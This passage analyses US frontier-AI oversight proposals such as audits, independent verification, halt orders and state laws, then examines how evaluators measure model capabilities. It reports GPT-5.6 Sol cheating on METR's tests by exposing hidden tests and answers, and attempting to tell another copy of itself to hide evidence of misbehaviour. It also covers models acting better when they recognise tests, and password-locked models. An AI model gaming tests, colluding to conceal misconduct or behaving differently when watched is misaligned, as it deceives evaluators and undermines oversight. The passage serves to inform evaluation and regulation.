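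A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives only the company's identity, offices, main owners and contacts, and officials don't approve or reject it, so it isn't a licence. As in New York, the filings would give officials a list of the companies that owe reports. The penalty for operating without a current statement would be $10,000 a day. The developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, gains $2 million from each day on the market, so the penalty would be only 0.5% of its gain.

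The model report is due before or at release, as in California. An incident report is due within 72 hours, and theft of the weights counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The bill treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million.

In the earlier example, where officials caught half of all lies, deterring Kestrel's developer from hiding a failed test took a fine of more than $120 million. If a court treated the false report as one continuing violation, the maximum fine would reach that level after 120 days. If an auditor exposed the lie in the first month, the maximum fine would be about $30 million, so fast detection would weaken the fine as a deterrent.

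### Compliance and adequacy

The bill has two kinds of audit, one of compliance and one of adequacy. Kestrel might promise in its framework to test the model on 50 hacking tasks before release and hold it back if it completes more than ten. A compliance auditor would check whether Kestrel ran the tasks, counted the results correctly and kept its promise. An adequacy auditor would assess whether ten is a safe limit, whether the tasks resemble real attacks and what Kestrel would do if an attacker got past the safeguards.

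A compliance audit is the easier of the two to do well because the auditor can compare the company's records with a written text. Such an audit could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, since the auditor would have been entitled to see the evidence about autonomy that the Midas Project could not see. The auditor would still have had to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous wording meant.

As under SB 53, companies would have a reason to promise little. A company that promised to run 50 tasks and ran 49 would have to explain the deviation, even if its model was much safer than that of a company that had promised none. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

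IVOs would judge adequacy against the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets this standard if its safeguards ensure that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO values Kestrel's benefits at $20 billion and thinks a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Kestrel then passes only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 2%. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions.

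The definition also makes it easier for useful models to pass. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1%, Kestrel would pass even if a cheap extra filter could halve that chance. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for assessments and could perhaps demand more, but an IVO that followed only the definition would have no reason to insist on the filter.

The government would approve each IVO's methods rather than prescribe tests itself. An applicant for a licence must submit its benchmarks, its procedure for correcting faults and its plan for keeping up with new technology. The Under Secretary may license it only after finding every part of the plan adequate. IVOs could adopt better tests without waiting for new legislation, and competition between them might lead to better tests. But developers could also choose the IVO with the easiest tests.

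In the original draft, a single licensed IVO would have audited compliance and assessed adequacy for each developer with revenue above $500 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The July bill doesn't require compliance auditors to have a licence, which should make them easier to find. It also limits the adequacy assessment to very large companies. A developer with $4 billion of revenue over three years would have to show that it followed its own rules, but no independent assessor would have to judge whether those rules were adequate.

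### From assessment to correction

An IVO must send each assessment to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. Officials would therefore see the findings before the developer had prepared its reply. If Kestrel's developer received an assessment on 1 March, the bill's timetable would run as follows:

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The IVO sends its assessment, with any recommended corrections, to the developer and the government |
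| 14 | 15 March | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do |
| 21 | 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | 31 March | The developer sends the government its own report, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment |

These are the latest dates. If the developer replied on day 5, the IVO's opinion would be due on day 12.

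Suppose the IVO reports that testers got past Kestrel's cyberattack filter in an hour. It recommends a stronger filter and, until the new filter is ready, a limit on who can use the model for security work. The developer promises a new filter by June but rejects the limit. On 22 March the IVO concludes that this response is not adequate, and by 31 March the developer has passed that opinion to the government.

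The developer would then have met every deadline, and Kestrel could stay on the market unchanged. The bill sets deadlines for the developer to answer, but none for completing a correction. Its list of punishable violations covers failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, missing a report or misleading the government, but not rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary must write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap.

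A reasonable argument for leaving the decision with the developer is that making every recommendation binding would in effect let a private firm license models, and a mistaken recommendation could shut down a useful product. Publication also puts some pressure on the developer, and a person later hurt by Kestrel could use the rejected recommendation as evidence in court. But a company that expects to earn $2 million a day may accept the bad publicity.

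### Between assessments

Routine assessments take place every six months, regardless of when the developer releases a model. If the company releases Kestrel the day after an assessment, the next routine one could be about 182 days away, and a correction made at the end of the 30-day timetable would come about 212 days after release. If the harm is again spread evenly over the first year, a correction then would prevent 42% of it, compared with 60% in the European example. An IVO could choose to assess the company more often.

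An IVO must also send a supplemental report within seven days if it decides that:

- an earlier finding that the risks were acceptable no longer holds;
- corrections it recommended earlier would no longer be enough;
- something the developer told the government after an assessment is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading.

If the IVO concluded on 10 May that a new kind of jailbreak defeated Kestrel's filter, its report would be due by 17 May. The developer would have until 24 May to reply, and the IVO would have until 31 May to judge the reply. The reply and the IVO's opinion would reach the Commerce Department by 7 June. California has no equivalent rule, so this would be an improvement for the largest companies.

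The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, to reproduce a finding, check a promised correction or examine a model after an incident or a major change. In the filter example, officials could have an IVO return in June to see whether the new filter worked. This seems the most useful of the bill's checks, because the developer can't predict its date or subject.

### The power to stop a model

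If an IVO decides that a model's safeguards are inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and may also act without a referral.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with supporting facts, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding.

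An order also covers modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned, compressed or merged ones, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. Without this rule, Kestrel's developer could avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and selling it under another name. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it. It doesn't bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded published weights, and someone who stole the weights would presumably ignore it.

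Violating an order carries much heavier penalties than filing a bad report. The fine can be $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison. For a company that gains $2 million a day from Kestrel, the fine would make defiance unprofitable if the chance of punishment were above 20%.

The bill therefore combines acceptance on filing with a power to halt a model. Kestrel could go on sale the day its developer published the model report, and officials would have to justify withdrawing it. The letter Anthropic received in June gave no specifics, but an order under the bill would have to describe the dangerous circumstances, state the conditions for lifting the order and, where possible, explain what the developer could fix.

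A short order would still receive little outside scrutiny. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional one. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of similar length could end before a judge reviewed it. The Secretary would also run the hearing on his own order, although he would have to show adequate evidence for it. He would have to send Congress a copy within three days but wouldn't have to publish it. The need for quick action may justify this limited scrutiny if thousands of lives are at stake, but a company might lose several weeks of sales to a mistaken order and have no remedy.

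The bill would also stop other federal officials, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This only partly addresses the complaint about "de facto licensing", because an official could still use export controls and give a different reason, such as keeping an ordinary military advantage.

The requirement for imminent risk would make it hard to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak, which would meet Anthropic's objection. It also leaves a wide gap between narrow jailbreaks and imminent disasters. The IVO might consider Kestrel's broken filter inadequate, but the Secretary couldn't restrict the model under this power if the failure didn't threaten an imminent disaster.

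### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers would hire and pay both kinds of auditor. For compliance audits, the bill bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. It leaves the detailed conflict rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. These rules can prevent crude bribery, but an auditor also wants to be rehired. The bill doesn't limit how long a developer can keep a friendly IVO or how soon it can replace a strict one.

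An IVO would have to weigh the risk of losing a client against the risk of losing its licence. Suppose it has three clients that each pay $10 million a year, and a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing one of them. The expected cost of a harsh report is then $3 million a year. A lenient report could lose the IVO its licence, and with it all $30 million. Leniency is therefore more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10%. For an IVO with only one client, the threshold is 30%. IVOs with several clients should therefore be more independent, but few developers will be large enough to need an IVO.

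The licensing rules try to make leniency riskier for an IVO. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction, but the developer failed to carry it out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to write down every weakness it sees. It might also protect itself by recommending far more corrections than necessary, and a developer that receives 200 recommendations may overlook the few that matter. If the country had only two or three IVOs, officials might hesitate to revoke one's licence.

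Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses when a catastrophic risk from a model it had assessed came true. The only exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If Kestrel carried out a cyberattack that cost a bank $2 billion but injured nobody, the bank could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately ignored the weakness.

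Without protection from liability, sensible firms might all refuse the work, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor many times over. But this supports a cap on damages better than it supports near-total immunity. A cap of, say, five years' fees would let a firm insure itself and still leave it with money at risk. The bill bans knowing misrepresentation by IVOs but sets no fine for it, so apart from other laws against deceiving the government, an IVO has almost nothing at stake except its licence.

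A government could also assign auditors and pay them from a fee on developers. Auditors would then have no need to please the companies they audit, although officials might assign people who don't understand a company's systems. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers to let laboratories choose auditors without requiring the auditors to have government licences. It thinks this avoids the common faults of government-run licensing, but it would also remove the bill's main protection against lenient auditors.

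### Whether there are enough auditors

Evidence about outside testers' capacity is limited. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He was promoting his own bill for such reviews, so his claim needs independent support. The claim is plausible for weapons-related tests, which may depend on classified information.

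The FRONTIER Act allows for the possibility that there is no market for IVOs yet. Developers' duty to hire an IVO begins a year after officials license the first one able to take on a client. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. An IVO may subcontract specialised work, such as biological testing, but remains responsible for the result.

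This caution makes the scheme slow to start. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would have been due by 30 June. If the first licence then took six more months, the deadline for hiring an IVO would fall at the end of 2028, and the IVO's first routine assessment might not arrive until mid-2029. If ten companies then qualified as very large, IVOs would have to write at least 20 assessments a year, in addition to supplemental reports and compliance audits.

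A mandate could increase the supply of auditors, since firms have little reason to recruit specialists until someone is required to buy their services. The risk is that firms will recruit from the few laboratories they will have to assess, or hire people who can check paperwork but can't judge a hacking test. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that earlier versions of a Virginia bill would have licensed IVOs, but the version that became law only orders a study of the idea.

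### Illinois, California and the White House accord

Illinois has already enacted a law, SB 315, that will require yearly audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million from 2028; Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to National Law Review. The auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, but they don't need a licence.

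The White House accord of 29 September is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board reads the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

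| Scheme | Who audits | What the auditor examines | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Outside party hired by the developer | Whether the developer follows its framework | Yearly | Redacted report published; fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Licensed IVO hired by the developer | Whether safeguards and governance are adequate | At least every six months | Timed response, redacted report published, referral if the danger is imminent |
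| Illinois SB 315 | Outside expert hired by the developer | Substantial compliance with the law, and internal controls | Yearly from 2028 | Redacted report published; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Outside auditor chosen by the company | Whether controls and monitoring work as intended | Not specified | Report to a board committee; no penalty in the accord |

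The 2025 version of California's SB 813 provided for private bodies, designated by the state, to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, and a developer that obtained it would gain some protection against lawsuits. That protection gave developers a reason to take part, but it could also shield a developer whose certifier had made a mistake. Another California bill, AB 1405, in its 2025 version required auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct, but didn't require frontier developers to hire them on any schedule.

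As written, the accord is the weakest of these schemes. It sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish the results. A company could hire a friendly consultant, give the report to its board and announce that it had passed. According to the Cato Institute, the Federal Trade Commission might enforce the accord by punishing a company that publicly promised an audit and didn't carry it out. The Commission would find it easier to prove that no audit took place than that an audit was too lenient.

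Cato also notes that a new laboratory that hasn't signed the accord would have no obligations under it, and that nobody has said whether a good audit would protect a company from government action. The accord's advantage is that its signatories could start at once, while the FRONTIER Act requires long preparation. By signing, they also commit publicly to outside audits and acknowledge that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

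### Where the bill stands

As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Obernolte said that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The Democrats won the House in the November elections. Frank Pallone, their senior member on the Energy and Commerce Committee, is in line to become its chairman in January, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026).

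Trahan is now rewriting the bill. The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, so it could displace Illinois's audits. On 19 November she released a summary, but not the full text, of a version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

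The disagreement over state laws matters for audits because Illinois could test audits before a federal scheme begins. Matt Schruers, the head of the trade association CCIA, wants a consistent national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the original draft, but the July bill's restriction on states has no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to that bill.

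Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would have the NSA review covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Kestrel's developer would face a binding review of up to 60 days before release, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could release the model at once and resolve any disagreements with its auditor afterwards.

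## Checking a capability claim: the time-horizon scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

An IVO assessing a model under the FRONTIER Act and an NSA official reviewing one under Gottheimer's bill would have much the same job, which is to check the developer's claims about what its model can and can't do. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) published its findings on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened the limited preview. It calculated scores of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours from the same set of test runs, and considered none of them a robust measurement.

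### What a time horizon measures

The hours in a time-horizon score describe how hard a task is. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts the same tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the humans.

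The score is a weaker guide to performance in ordinary jobs than it seems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, which most office work lacks.

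Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a human needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours has an 80% chance of completing a task of just under three hours and a 20% chance of completing one of 45 hours.

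To place the curve, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves, and by 2026 it was running out of hard ones. Only five of its 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Its range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, was narrower, at 75 to 350 minutes. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its abilities ended.

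### One set of runs, three scores

GPT-5.6 Sol added a new difficulty by cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual software for running agents. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

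| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first score puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last score is nearly seven working weeks, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

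A simplified example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. Suppose Kestrel makes ten attempts at tasks that take a human 30 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if testers leave those runs out (three of five), and 80% if cheating counts as success. With k at 1, the formula gives

h = 30 × p / (1 − p),

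so Kestrel's horizon is about 13, 45 or 120 hours. METR fits its curve to tasks of many lengths, but the effect is similar. The longest tasks have the most influence on where the curve ends up, and there are few of them, so a handful of disputed runs can move the result a long way.

Each of Sol's three scores has its own weakness. The lowest depends on how well METR detects cheating. METR searches the runs with keywords and language models, and several people then review the suspicious ones. Any cheating they miss still counts as success. The middle score leaves out the runs with cheating, which removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest score is far beyond the range the task suite can measure. The interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes that the first scoring rule is correct, so it understates the uncertainty.

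When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, it removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, in which case a different prompt might have produced a different horizon.

Even without cheating, the scores depend on choices that have little to do with the model. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had cut recent horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November to allow for uncertainty about the human times. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in those times as large as the difference between one human tester and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a score of 11.3 hours could become anything from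 about 5 to 26 hours. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a regulator can put more trust in the rate of progress than in any single model's score.

METR still reached a conclusion about risk. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's "critical" threshold for self-improvement. But it based this conclusion on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, so part of the evidence for an independent judgement came from the developer.

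### What a regulator could call false

Suppose Kestrel's developer had received the same three results and wrote in its model report only that "the model has a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours". The statement would pass if an auditor checked that the tests took place, that the testers counted cheating as failure and that the arithmetic was right. An investor brochure advertising more than 270 hours could also pass if it mentioned the scoring rule.

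The more useful number depends on what officials want to know. If they want to know how much software work Kestrel can do as instructed, they should count cheating as failure. If they are worried about hacking, a run in which the model broke into the test environment and took the answers is important evidence of skill, which would be lost if the run were recorded only as a failed programming task.

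The developer would be making a false statement if it wrote that the testers had found no cheating, that they considered the result robust, or that 11.3 hours was the most the model could manage. Leaving out the other two scores would be harder to punish. California forbids misleading statements as well as false ones, but the developer could reply that it had reported the result of METR's standard method in good faith. The European Code of Practice requires every relevant test result, so officials would only have to show that the report was incomplete.

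The best remedy is probably to require the report to list the number of successes, failures and suspected cases of cheating for each length of task. An official could then work out all three horizons in an afternoon, and the developer's choice between them would matter much less.

Some claims stay uncertain even after a much closer look. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold it had set, at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company examining the claim, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Its best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. The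 estimate is too uncertain to show that Anthropic was wrong, and it describes October, two months after the claim.

Outsiders can't settle the matter either. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic said the details could help competitors speed up their own research. OpenAI had similar power over the Sol evaluation, because its lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the reviewers changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that evaluators get access only at the companies' discretion.

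A correct score can also mislead people who take it as a measure of everyday work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle real tasks that would take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. The forecasts were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from measuring tasks by how long people take, because a company's own experts may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave the forecasts three or four times as long as the company data show.

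METR has since made its tests more like real research, with a new suite that includes longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People have to grade such tasks, so a developer and an auditor could also disagree about the grades.

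### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Unlike a chemical, a model has settings, and its score depends on elicitation, which includes the software around the model (the harness). If Kestrel completes a dangerous task once, the testers know that it can, but a failure shows only that it failed with that set-up.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the difference can be. The benchmark is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for the same model on the same day: 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from a standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations.

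The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. With OpenAI's features and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the standard harness. On the standard harness, it scored lower at low effort (17.5%) than at "none" (35.2%). Testers therefore can't assume that raising the most obvious setting will show the most a model can do.

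According to ARC Prize, the standard harness is better for comparing companies, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second is usually more relevant to a regulator worried about misuse, because an attacker will use whatever works. If a law required government review above a score of 80%, the choice of harness would determine whether Astra was covered.

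Reporters quickly mixed up scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra had scored 62.7%. On that harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, instead of almost 13 times.

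OpenAI had found the problem in July while investigating why Sol did so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the low scores puzzled the company because Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep looking until the score went up, but a developer whose model scores low on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge has a reason to stop looking. Developers should therefore report how much effort they put into elicitation, and outside testers should be free to try harder.

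METR first tries out different harnesses on a small set of practice tasks, then runs about 1,000 attempts on the real ones. In theory the runs take a day, but with breakdowns and checks for cheating, the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. This would fit within a 30-day review but leave little time to repeat the work with a second set-up.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, not to act covertly, for example by withholding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, measured across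 26 kinds of evaluation in more than 180 simulated settings designed to elicit such actions.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. They acted covertly less often when the researchers strengthened this belief and more often when the researchers weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. Suppose Kestrel misbehaves in 10% of ordinary sessions, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 1% of their runs.

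Later models have made this harder to ignore. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and saw so much awareness of being tested that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR observed that Sol also reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment.

The incidents of misconduct that OpenAI reported included attempts by Sol to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared the incidents, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional test before release can't determine whether such a model misbehaves less or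 hides it better, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Chemicals agencies don't face this problem, because a substance can't learn what a laboratory tests for.

### Whether the tested version is the one on sale

The product customers use combines the model's weights with hidden instructions, tools, filters and settings such as how long the model may reason, and a developer can change any of these quickly. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the weights and to a "railfree" version, a name that suggests fewer restrictions. Testing a version with fewer restrictions is the right way to find out what a thief could do with the weights, but it is little help in judging whether the filters on the public product work.

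METR's results came out before the general release, and Altman didn't specify the "many changes" OpenAI had made during its talks with the government. METR's horizons still apply to the underlying model if those changes affected only the filters, but they may not if OpenAI retrained it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also covers two smaller models, Terra and Luna, to which METR's measurements of Sol don't apply.

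Meta caused a public dispute over this problem in April 2025, when it released Llama 4 Maverick. It advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But the version on the leaderboard was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one it released for download. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy didn't match what it expected from developers, and tightened its rules. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

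Meta had mentioned the experimental version in the small print, and the votes were real, so an auditor who checked only the score would have found nothing wrong. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, later reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the release. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with some random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. An auditor therefore needs to know how many versions a developer tried as well as which one it submitted.

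### Four ways to match two versions

The simplest evidence is a hash of the weights, the same kind of fingerprint an auditor can use to check a training run. If the tester records the hash of Kestrel's weights and an inspector later finds the same hash on the company's server, the two files are identical. The match doesn't show that the company uses this file to serve customers. Compressing the weights to save money also changes the hash completely, even if the model behaves almost the same, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask questions. To cover the rest of the product, the developer would also have to hash the instructions, tools and filters.

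Signed test logs make it possible to detect later changes to a test record. The tester's computer stores each prompt, answer and setting, adds a hash of the previous entry and signs the result. If someone later deletes a run, the hashes no longer match. An intact log proves that nobody has altered it since the tester signed it, but it can't show that the tests were any good. It also can't show whether the developer ran 20 earlier tests and disclosed only one, unless developers have to register each test before they run it.

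Secure hardware can connect the file to a running service. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can load a model into protected memory and issue a signed statement of what they loaded. A customer or inspector can use this statement to confirm that the machine is running the tested version. The statement covers only that machine, and it can be trusted only if the signing keys are secret. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted such keys, and a developer that owns its data centre has that access.

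An auditor without access to the hardware can compare outputs. For *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and compared the answers with those from the original weights. Eleven of the services gave a detectably different pattern of answers. The test can't identify the cause of a difference, which could be compression, a technical fault or deception.

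A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch. If the released Kestrel behaves differently on only one prompt in 100,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 1% chance of finding a difference. A password-locked model, which hides its abilities until someone enters the right phrase, would almost certainly pass. To detect that kind of deception, the auditor needs to check the hash or the hardware.

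### How much 100 clean trials prove

Even if the tested and released versions are identical, a clean result leaves room for a surprising amount of danger. Let p be the chance that Kestrel does something dangerous in one trial. The chance of seeing nothing dangerous in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

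(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 100 clean trials, the true rate could still be 3%.

| Clean trials | Rate they can't rule out | Where such a number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Random samples per test under the European Code |
| 6 | 39% | METR's attempts at each task |
| 100 | 3% | – |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | – |
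| 3 million | 0.0001% | – |

The shortcut is too rough for the first two rows, so the table uses the exact formula. The true rate may be far below these limits, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. If users made a million similar attempts after release, 100 clean trials would be compatible with up to 30,000 dangerous successes.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what happens after release. If Kestrel attempts each of ten tasks ten times, the 100 results may contain little more information than ten, and ten clean trials are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. Attackers look for a prompt that works and then share it, rather than choosing prompts at random, so the average rate is a poor guide to what a determined person can achieve. If the model recognises the tests, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests. And if the developer retrains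 the model in a way that could affect the result, the count of trials has to restart from zero.

Testing every risk 3,000 times would be expensive for long tasks and impossible for tests that need human volunteers, but a regulator could at least ask developers to report how many trials they ran. A developer could truthfully write "We observed no dangerous successes" after five trials or after 5,000.

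### The biology trial of 2025

Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Its report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came out in February 2026. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little experience into two groups, one that could use language models and one that had only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together represented the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

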